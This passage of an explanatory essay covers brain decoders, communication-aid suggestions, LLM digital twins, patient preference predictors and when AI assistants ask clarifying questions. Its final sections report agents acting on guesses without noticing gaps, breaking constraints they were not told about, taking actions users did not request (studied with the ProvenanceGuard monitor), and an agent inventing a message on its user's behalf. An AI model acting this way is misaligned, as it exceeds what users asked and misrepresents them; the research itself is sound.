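| A system that also receives the timing of each word | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.026 |

The last system has the lowest score with real data but the largest advantage over noise. Someone who saw only the first column would probably choose a system that gets less information from the brain.

There is good evidence that EEG contains some information about individual words. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain, 2026), a report from the company nubrain, describes about 49 hours of recordings from one person, who read words from Sherlock Holmes stories one at a time. The researchers varied the font, size, colour and spacing at random so that a word did not always look the same. A decoder ranked the words from a stretch of text by how well they fitted each piece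 of EEG. The researchers counted how often the right word was in the top ten. They then subtracted the score they got after shuffling the decoder's predictions within the same stretch, so knowing which story the person was reading could not improve the result.

Marquardt and colleagues trained 576 versions of their decoder in the main experiment, and all of them beat the shuffled baseline, by 6.7 percentage points on average. In the set-up with the largest average gain, the decoder beat it by 7.8 points. When they removed the EEG from the decoder's input, leaving only each word's position in the text, it still gained 2.7 points. About a third of the gain in that set-up therefore came from position alone, and without this control they would have attributed all of it to the brain. A simpler version that did not use position gained 7.5 points, all from the EEG recorded as the person read each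 word. The researchers had no separate final test set, so they treat their figures as upper limits.

*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) also gives an optimistic answer and presents a new dataset for testing decoders without teacher forcing. But Yang, Duan and colleagues note that its central test uses sentences that recur across recording sessions. Recognizing a repeated sentence is easier than producing a new one.

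These people were reading or hearing words that researchers had chosen, not trying to communicate. Seeing a word produces a strong, well-timed response in the brain. Marquardt and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Csaky and others that compared reading with inner speech, using five words that a patient might need. Decoders identified the word people were reading 30–40% of the time, when chance was 20%. When people said the words silently to themselves, the decoders did no better than chance.

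### Implanted speech decoders

Electrodes inside the skull pick up much clearer signals. In most implanted speech systems, a paralysed person tries to speak, a decoder converts the brain activity into speech sounds, and a language model turns the sounds into words. Researchers measure *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. Yang, Duan and colleagues report that a participant in a 2024 study by Card and others copied sentences from a 50-word vocabulary with an error rate of 0.44%. The next day, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the rate was 9.8%.

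A language model could not have predicted nine out of ten words in sentences it had never been given. Given only a sentence's first word and length, Zhou and Liu's language model missed nearly all the content words. The copying task resembles a message-passing test because the participant knows a sentence that the decoder has not been given.

The language model still has a large effect on accuracy. In Brain-to-Text '24, a competition in which teams decoded the same 1,200 sentences of attempted speech, the baseline system got 9.76% of the words wrong and the best later system got 5.10% wrong. The systems also differed in how they read the brain signals, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the language model. Researchers can separate the two effects by measuring errors in the decoded speech sounds before the language model corrects them.

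Researchers working with implants were using good controls long before the 2024 audit. *Brain-to-text*, a 2015 study with electrodes on the surface of the brain, trained comparison models on recordings shifted in time, so the brain activity was real but no longer lined up with the words. These models used the same dictionary and language model, so their score measured how well the system could do without useful information from the brain. *Feasibility of decoding covert speech in ECoG with a Transformer*, a 2024 study, made a similar comparison with signals shuffled in time.

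A decoder can also rely heavily on a language model and still depend on brain activity. In 2023 Tang and others used functional MRI to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were listening to. Yang, Duan and colleagues report that replacing the scores based on brain activity with random ones reduced the decoder's performance to chance. Erasing the text decoded so far made the output go wrong for a while, but the brain data could then correct it.

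A decoder with good average accuracy can still get individual messages wrong. If one word in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, only about a third of ten-word sentences will be completely right. The language model also tends to replace rare words with common ones. Yang, Duan and colleagues note that this can conflict with what the person means when the message contains names, negation or unusual expressions. Dropping the "not" from "I do not want the operation" is an error in only one of six words, but it reverses the meaning and leaves a fluent sentence.

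Inner speech is harder to decode, even with implants. In a 2025 study by Kunz and others, two participants imagined saying prompted sentences, and the decoder's error rates with a 125,000-word vocabulary were 26% and 54%.

Users can catch many errors if they can see the text. One man uses an implanted system at home without a researcher present and corrects the text with his eyes or a cursor he controls with his brain. In conversation, 92% of his sentences were at least mostly correct, including those he had corrected. That figure is a good measure of how well he can communicate with the system, but it overstates the decoder's accuracy. The system has also printed nonsense while he was apparently asleep, so text on the screen does not always mean he was trying to say something.

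### Communication aids and the user's veto

Many people who cannot speak can type, but slowly. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) gives typical speeds of 12 to 18 words a minute for users of *augmentative and alternative communication* (AAC), which includes devices that speak or display typed text. Ordinary speech runs at 125 to 185 words a minute. A 12-word reply that takes about five seconds to say can take a minute to type, and by then the conversation may have moved on.

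Some aids suggest complete sentences from a few typed keywords, and others expand abbreviations. The woman who wants her lawyer could type "iwtsms", the first letters of "I want to see my solicitor", but these letters fit "I want to see my sister" equally well. The likelihood ratio between the two sentences is 1, so the language model's prior probabilities alone determine which appears first. Giving the model the conversation so far can help. If someone has just asked about her will, the model may rank "solicitor" first.

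She can look at the suggestion and refuse to send it if it is wrong, which is a strong protection against projection. Most people in the EEG experiments could not do this, and a facilitated speller could not stop a false message.

The protection depends on how well the user can use the veto. The *I, Robot?* study assumes someone who can read, compare suggestions and edit text. A patient who can only answer "yes" or "no" through a brain interface has to veto suggestions through that same unreliable channel. Suppose 30% of suggested sentences are wrong. If the patient's answers come through correctly 90% of the time, about 5% of the accepted sentences will be wrong. At 60%, about 22% of the accepted sentences will be wrong.

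A user with a perfectly reliable veto may still accept sentences that are not quite right. Suppose a friend asks how a concert was. The user wants to say "Loud, but the drummer was wonderful", which takes 24 seconds at 15 words a minute. The aid suggests "It was great, thanks!", which takes one tap to send. The user accepts it because it is true enough, and the friend doesn't hear about the drummer.

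Accepting a suggestion shows only that replacing it didn't seem worth the effort. Weinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with limited movement often needed disproportionate effort to reject or edit a suggestion. People will probably accept more suggestions as their typing gets slower, even if the suggestions have not improved. A developer who judges an aid by its acceptance rate could therefore think that its suggestions best match what the slowest typists want to say.

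The same mistake can enter a decoder's training. The implanted system that Card and others described in 2024 updates itself using sentences that the user has confirmed as correct. If a tired user confirms sentences that are only close enough, the system will train on its own wording as if it were what the user was trying to say.

Suggestions can also change what a person wants to say. Weinberg and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which writing assistants with built-in opinions influenced what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. The experiments tested general writing tools, so the effect on AAC users may be different. A veto offers little protection against this influence. If the woman sees "sister" and decides she would like a visit from her too, she will sincerely accept the sentence, and her solicitor will not come.

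### Accepting a sentence and being its author

*Why So Serious?*, an earlier study by Weinberg and others, found that some AAC users were willing to give up some authorship under time pressure to reply sooner. Others worried about authenticity, or that the AI might change how they saw themselves. Some felt uncomfortable when they could no longer clearly separate the system's voice from their own. An earlier study by Valencia and others found that AAC users feared that relying on AI responses would make them look lazy or inauthentic.

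Such a trade is not always a loss of control, since the user takes responsibility for a sentence by choosing to send it. A joke that arrives a minute late may no longer be funny, and a user can reasonably prefer a timely one in someone else's words. People who can speak also use stock phrases and sign greeting cards they did not write.

But accepting a message is not the same as being its author. If a user types "coffee" and accepts "I'd love a coffee with you this afternoon", the wish for coffee came from the user. The language model added "with you" and "this afternoon", which the user may have accepted only because they did no harm. A friend who hears the sentence cannot tell which parts came from the user, and users may also find it hard to describe the difference. In research by Draxler and others on the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", people often did not feel that they owned text an AI had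 written for them, but still declared themselves its authors. They felt more ownership mainly when they had more influence on the text, and personalizing the model was not enough to produce that feeling.

*I, Robot?* tested personalization over a much longer period. Tobias Weinberg, the lead author, has been a full-time AAC user for more than a decade. He recorded everything he typed to communicate for seven months. He and his colleagues trained a language model on this text, and he then used its suggestions every day for three months.

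Because he knew that the system was saving his conversations, he avoided swear words and certain jokes. Before training the model, he also removed expressions that he did not want it to produce on its own. As a result, the model's language was more polite than his own. In everyday conversation, it did well at capturing his multicultural way of talking, but it sometimes suggested intimate details about his life in front of the wrong people.

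This account comes from one person, who can use a full keyboard and designed the system himself, so other users may have very different experiences. His account is valuable because he knew which jokes he had held back. An outside researcher with only the transcripts would have seen a model that closely matched its training data, and could easily have concluded that it represented him accurately.

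A personalized model has a better prior, but it still predicts what someone would usually say. People often most need to be understood when they want to say something unusual. If a man has accepted his medication every morning for a year, his model will probably suggest a message accepting it today, even if he has changed his mind.

For most messages, the user can decide how much wording to leave to the model. For a serious message, such as consent to surgery, a doctor can ask the patient to turn off the suggestions and type the important words in full. This takes longer, but nobody has to work out afterwards whether the patient intended the wording or overlooked a mistake in a suggestion, such as a missing "not".

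## Language models that answer on a particular person's behalf

The woman who wanted her solicitor could refuse a wrong suggestion before anyone else read it, but other systems answer when the person is not there to object. A *digital twin* is a language model that receives one person's past answers and then answers new questions as that person. Companies already sell twins as a substitute for survey respondents, and some ethicists want to use a similar system to predict which treatment an unconscious patient would choose. A plausible answer could come from the signal, which is the record of past answers, or from the prior, which is whatever the model has learned about people in general.

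### The Columbia mega-study

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 1,784 members of Twin-2K-500, a panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. The researchers preregistered the studies and their 164 outcomes, recording what they would measure before collecting the data. The new questions covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and misinformation. For each participant, GPT-4.1 received the person's full record and answered the same new questions.

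The researchers scored accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which is high if the people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. For comparison, they gave the same model only 14 demographic facts about each person, or no personal data, and they also generated random answers:

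| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers get an accuracy of 0.629, because a random point on a short scale is often close to the right one, so 0.748 is less impressive than it may seem. The full record added only 0.014 to the accuracy of a model that knew nothing about the person, and its advantage over demographics could easily be due to chance. It improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question. The model without personal data had a correlation slightly above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and its answers varied with the version.

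Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and different settings. The highest correlation they got was 0.232.

### Why accuracy and correlation tell different stories

Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar demographics who rate how little control they feel they have, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Given their full records, it might answer 3 and 5, again missing each by one point. The accuracy is the same, but only the second pair of answers shows which person feels less in control.

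Twins can therefore be fairly accurate by giving typical answers, but they get a good correlation only by telling people apart. Correlation also misses some errors, since twins that added two points to everyone's answer would still put people in the right order. A pollster could use such twins to find which voters are most open to a policy, but someone whose twin answers for them needs the answer itself to be right.

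Peng and colleagues use the term *insufficient individuation* for twins that differ too little from one another and stay too close to the model's default. The twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-record twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from those of the people they represented, but only 0.175 from those of the model with no personal data.

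They were closer still, at 0.132, to the twins that knew only demographics. Peng and colleagues call this *stereotyping*, because the model seems to answer for someone of that age, income and party and to make little use of the rest of the record. These distances are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they look. The two sets of answers were bound to be similar, because the full record includes the same 14 facts and the same model wrote both sets. People's own answers also change from day to day, so even an excellent twin would differ somewhat from the person. The stronger evidence is that hundreds of extra answers barely improved the accuracy.

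One possible reason is that the records had little to do with the new questions. To check this, the researchers trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome on real participants' answers to that question. Even with 650 participants, the correlation stayed below 0.29, so part of the problem lies in the records.

The twins also gave more favorable answers about hiring algorithms than the people they represented, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A company that asked twins about its hiring software would therefore get more favorable answers than its applicants would give.

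### More favourable results

The team that created Twin-2K-500 had reported that twins were about 72% accurate on questions held back from the records, or 88% as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a different kind of record. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and took it again two weeks later. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 and counts how often the model picked exactly the same answer as the person:

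| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were hardly better than choosing the most common answer, but the interviews and surveys clearly gave the model information about the individual. Park and colleagues also repeated the individuation test from the mega-study. The demographic version agreed with a model that had no personal data 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. The version with the interview and survey agreed with the model that had no personal data 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

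The results differ from the mega-study's partly because the questions were closer to what the records covered. A life interview covers much the same ground as a survey about work, religion and family. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped substantially, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are legitimate, but they don't help much with a question that nothing in the record touches on. When participants played economic games for real money, the model with the interview and survey did no better than one that predicted the average choice for everyone.

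The earlier favourable correlations are also hard to compare with the mega-study's. Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person, so a twin could score well by knowing which questions most people answer with a high number. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question, where that knowledge doesn't help. The two teams also used different models, and the newer model may account for some of the improvement.

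Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, found even higher correlations, up to 0.590, with twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. Giving one of their models a participant's full record raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over giving it no personal data. But they built the twins from some of the survey's questions and tested them on others, and only about 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about matters such as jobs, income, housing and migration, where one fact often implies another. The result shows that models can fill gaps in a detailed record, which is easier than working out what someone wants.

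### Comparing twins with the average answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, put twins up against a very simple rival, which predicts the average of other participants' answers for everyone. Like the device that always prints "yes", it ignores the person completely. It was more accurate than the twins in all four datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy of the twins | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual differences the twins explained |
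|---|---|---|---|
| The mega-study | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.3% |
| A 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.8% |

This resolves most of the conflict between the mega-study and the original Twin-2K-500 result. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original evaluation, the twins were 89.0% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Predicting the average answer for everyone, which requires no knowledge of the individual, scored higher, at 92.6%.

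The rival method has one unfair advantage, because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which a researcher asking a new question doesn't have. The twins' answers also reflected some information specific to the people they represented. They explained 4.4% of individual differences in the mega-study, but almost none when Ahn and colleagues matched each twin with a different participant. In Park and colleagues' data, which Ahn and colleagues did not analyse, the best twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points.

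People's inconsistency explains only part of what the twins missed. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and from these repeated answers Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation around the average answer was stable. Most of that stable part was specific to the question rather than a general tendency to answer high or low. For instance, a man who is cautious about money may still be keen to try an experimental drug. The twins, which drew on hundreds of the person's answers to other questions, recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

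The twins also failed to use some of the information in the records. A simple regression that learned from other participants' answers explained 9.0% of the individual differences in the mega-study, about twice as much as the twins did. Further training did not fix this. In one experiment, it widened the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the twins then recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before.

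The relevance of the information a model has about a person seems to matter more than the amount. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that when models predicted personality, the person's answers most closely related to the trait worked about as well as the full record, and both worked much better than demographics. On decision-making tasks, the twins were 68–72% accurate, but most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30. Roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in one task, which carries a risk of its own, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused it in the five models with reported figures, so most people who would have refused had a twin that accepted.

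Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* that a low average error is not in itself evidence of individualized behaviour. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, while two smaller models were off by 0.47 when they saw no posts. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users scored high on openness, so a model that rates everyone as open will do well on average but misdescribe the exceptions. The sample was small and the models are old, so the study is weak evidence of what current models can do, but a newer model with a low average error could have the same problem.

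Digital twins may still be useful to someone who only needs an average, though an average doesn't help a doctor who has to decide about one patient. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) treats the twins' usefulness for averages as something to establish separately for each quantity a researcher wants to estimate, and notes that realistic behaviour is not enough to establish it.

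### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, to make the choice that an incapacitated patient would have made. In the 16 studies described earlier, which David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed in 2006, surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin appointed under state law. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy overall.

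A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, so talking may sometimes help. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, notes that planning ahead does not reliably make surrogates more accurate.

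As with twins, the percentage alone does not show how much the surrogate knew about the patient. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, by Shalowitz and two colleagues, tested a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Many scenarios gave no exact odds, so the team applied the rule according to whether the description sounded hopeful. The rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why both did better than 68%.

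*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* gives a starker example, a scenario in which 200 patients could accept or refuse tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, after a stroke. Surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Only one of the five patients who would have refused had a surrogate who predicted it.

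Surrogates seem to rely partly on their own wishes when they don't know the other person's. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The predictions resembled their own choices. This alone does not prove projection, because couples may want similar things. Cases where partners disagree are a better test. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* adds that a surrogate might understand a partner's wishes and still choose differently, because one of them is more willing to take risks.

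Professionals can also fail to take a patient's values into account. *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke* describes an experiment in which clinicians read about imaginary critically ill patients. Some also learned what the patient valued, according to the family, but their recommendations did not differ from those of the other clinicians. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of care, and the surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they agreed.

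### Predicting from people like the patient

If a rule that uses no information about the patient can match the family, a better rule might outperform the family. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a rule, called a *patient preference predictor*, in 2014. They would survey many people about imagined medical situations and record characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices, then estimate how likely a particular patient is to want a treatment.

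*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of case the predictor is meant for. S, a 26-year-old woman, has been in a vegetative state for six months after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The predictor might report that most young women with her background would not want it. That could be useful to her family, but it is a forecast about women like S, and S may be an exception.

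Critics object that respecting patients means deciding for the patients' own reasons, and S did not form her views by consulting the statistics for her age group. Supporters can reply that a family's guess often rests on no better evidence, and that a wrong decision does not respect her either. The objection is stronger if doctors let the number settle the matter, because then nobody has a reason to ask S's relatives. If doctors treat it as one piece of evidence, her relatives can still bring up something she once said.

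In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 surrogates who had made decisions for a patient supported using a predictor. They wanted to control how doctors used it, and some worried that it could be biased against minorities or serve as an excuse to deny expensive care. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not the patient's predicted choice.

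### Personalized predictors

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, want to answer the critics with a predictor made by further training a language model on the patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records and past treatment choices, or on questionnaires about values that the patient filled in while well. They argue that the prediction for S could then be right even if she did not resemble other young women.

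The research on twins gives some reason to doubt this. If S never wrote about anything like tube feeding, the model may give the answer it would predict for a woman her age, written in S's style. Earp and colleagues mention a model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work that answered new questions convincingly in his style. But a convincing style is as poor a guide here as it was in facilitated communication, and it could persuade a grieving family that they were hearing from S. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models sound confident with or without good evidence, and suggest that the predictor should state how uncertain it is.

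Some critics say that a machine cannot appreciate the reasons behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If S had told her husband last month that she would refuse tube feeding, doctors would accept his report even if he never understood why. This reply is good when the predictor has found something equally clear in her records, but less convincing when it has inferred an answer from her shopping history, because then there is nothing to check except the reasoning.

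Patients may also care how others work out their wishes, and S might have hated the thought of a computer reading her emails. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to have a predictor and what information it may use. That does not help someone who never considered the question, and Earp and colleagues take no position on whether doctors could use a predictor without consent.

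*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, published in May 2026, objects to the personalized predictor ("P4" for short) on the grounds given in its title. The difficulty is real, because if a patient's emails clearly state a view on ventilators, the family can simply read it, and if they contain nothing relevant, the model has little to go on. A predictor would be most useful in between, where hints are scattered across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. No one yet knows whether models can combine such hints into a reliable medical prediction.

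In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. They point to a related system by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others, two of whom had earlier criticized the proposal. That system used somewhat different methods and was up to 70.6% accurate, about as accurate as human surrogates. But surrogates are not very accurate, so it would be more informative to compare the system with always predicting the most common choice in each scenario, and to check how often it was right about patients who chose differently.

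Earp and colleagues also cite the early result from Park and colleagues as an accuracy of about 85%, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers. But the 85% was accuracy divided by that consistency. By the same measure, always picking the most common answer would score 75%, based on the figures in the current version of Park and colleagues' paper.

Nobody can check a prediction with an unconscious patient. Illness may change the minds of patients who recover, so their later answers do not settle what they would have said before. Earp and colleagues would therefore test predictors on healthy people's answers to imagined scenarios and, where possible, on people who are about to lose the capacity to decide. Those tests are worth doing, though people facing a real decision may not choose as they did in an imagined one.

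Making the prediction earlier may be more promising. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that the predictor could draft an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments someone would want, while the person can still read and correct it. S could then have crossed out a wrong answer herself. People might still accept wording that is only roughly right, as users of communication aids do, so a doctor should go through the important choices with them.

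## When an assistant should guess and when it should ask

Nobody can ask S what she wants, but an AI assistant can usually ask its user. It has reason to ask when a request is *underspecified*, meaning the request leaves out something the assistant needs to know to do what the user wants. For example, "Cancel my Friday appointment" is underspecified if the user has two appointments that day.

The assistant can ask which appointment the user means. It can state an assumption and proceed ("I cancelled the dentist and kept the haircut"). Or it can cancel one appointment without noticing that there was a choice.

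### What research agents do with incomplete questions

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied *deep research agents*, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. They first collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent and had then reworded because the answer was not what they wanted. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of those first questions, 45% lacked scope, such as a time, place or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as what to compare.

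The researchers then had a language model strip the same kinds of information from complete questions in three existing tests, and checked the results by hand. Three agents answered both versions. Another model graded all the answers against what the complete question had asked for. On one of the tests, ResearchQA, the results for questions stripped of everything that applied were:

| Agent | Score on complete questions | Score on stripped questions | Asked | Stated an assumption | Proceeded unaware |
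|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1% | 29.4% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61.0% | 21.5% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0% | 33.4% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

"Unaware" here means that the agent didn't mention a gap in its reasoning or its answer. Asking probably lowered GPT-5.4's score, since agents that asked did so instead of answering.

Removing a single detail from a question could misdirect a report. One question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 83% to 42%. Removing scope or technical terms generally did more damage than removing preferences.

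Some of this loss was unavoidable. If a user replaces the name of a species with "a fungus", no agent can reliably guess which species they mean. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how much the agents stood to gain from asking than of their skill.

The incomplete questions did not lead to more hallucination. The share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims did not change significantly; for GPT-5.4, it fell from 70.9% to 68.8%. So a user who checked the citations would find nothing unusual in a report that answered a different question.

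For three of the four kinds of question with information removed, agents that stated an assumption lost more points than agents that didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large. If so, the assumption itself did no harm. But a user who finds a wrong assumption in a long report still has to request a new report.

### Tracing words to their source

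Wen and colleagues traced the words in the agents' search queries to find out what the agents used in place of the missing information. They assigned each word to the first of three sources that contained it: the user's question, the agent's earlier searches, or the documents it had retrieved. Words found in none of these presumably came from what the model had learned in training, which acts as its prior.

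When the researchers removed scope or terms from a question, a smaller share of the agents' search words came from the user and, in most cases, a larger share could be traced to neither the question nor the documents. The first change is partly automatic, because a shorter question contains fewer words to match. The agents also retrieved more new documents but did not take more of their search terms from them. The method is crude, since it counts a synonym of the user's word as untraced and credits the user with words the agent would have searched for anyway.

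*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Its program, ProvenanceGuard, checks that the agent has chosen a suitable tool and that details such as amounts and recipients follow from the user's request or from earlier results. If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel, the program should block a payment to Daniel or a request for $300. It should accept an amount of $1,700 if the user mentioned owing two months' rent at $850 a month.

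The program then checks whether the request allows only one reasonable action. A language model looks for alternatives without seeing what the agent proposed, so it is less likely to justify the agent's choice. This is a form of blinding, as in Pfungst's tests.

On 148 recorded runs that contained an action the user had not clearly asked for, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% on average, while a language model that simply judged each action missed 44.3%. On a second set of runs, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. It interrupted 13.0% of the runs in which the agent was doing the task correctly, compared with 31.2% for the simple judge.

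ProvenanceGuard, by She and colleagues, does not require a source for text that an agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, so it might not have stopped Muse from telling the buyer "Yep, I'm here!" An agent can easily make things up about its user in that kind of text.

### How often agents ask and what they gain

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long office, programming and tool-use tasks and let agents ask a simulated user for what was missing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on the programming tasks, while GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

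Asking helped a good deal on the tool-use tasks. Given three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the complete tasks. It solved 47% of the incomplete ones without asking and 78% when it could ask. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question.

The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet about the user's time. When told the user was a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions and its partial-credit score rose by 16.7 points. When the instructions did not mention the user's time, it asked 186 questions and the score rose by 23.3 points. When told a supervisor was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and the score rose by 25.6 points. Going from 124 to 186 questions added about 0.11 points per question, and going from 186 to 266 added only about 0.03.

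In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. When instructions were incomplete, agents using one harness asked the user a question in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% for the other three. Whether an assistant asks may therefore depend as much on the harness as on the model.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate what answers would have been worth, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same agent on the complete task:

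| What the instructions left out | Success as observed | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, such as which data is off limits | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A gap in the instructions can do the most harm when it hinders the agent least. An agent that doesn't know the goal tends to get stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told about a rule can finish the job and break the rule. When the constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but followed the rules in only 4.7% of runs.

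### A rule for asking

According to Pu and colleagues, an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information exceeds the burden of getting it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines that value as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now. A question therefore has no value if no answer would change what the assistant does.

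In the simplest case the assistant has a best guess, and the answer would settle the matter. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong and c the cost of the question. Guessing loses (1 − p) × L on average and asking always costs c, so the assistant should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel "my Friday appointment", and there is an 80% chance (p = 0.8) that they mean the dentist. Rebooking an appointment cancelled by mistake would take 10 minutes (L = 10), and answering a question would take 1 (c = 1). Guessing would lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, more than the 1 minute a question takes, so the assistant should ask.

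An overconfident assistant that puts p at 0.95 calculates an average loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes. That is less than the 1 minute it takes to ask, so it cancels the dentist without asking, as it would for any p above 0.9. Among 100 such users, the guess wastes 10 minutes for each of the 20 who meant the haircut, or 200 minutes in all, while asking everyone would have taken 100. The prior determines both what the assistant guesses and whether users get a chance to correct it beforehand. Unless the users it got wrong complain, the assistant can't find out that its p was too high.

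An assistant that doesn't realize it is guessing acts as if p were 1. The left side of the rule is then zero, however large L is, so the assistant would not ask a question even if the request were to delete someone's files.

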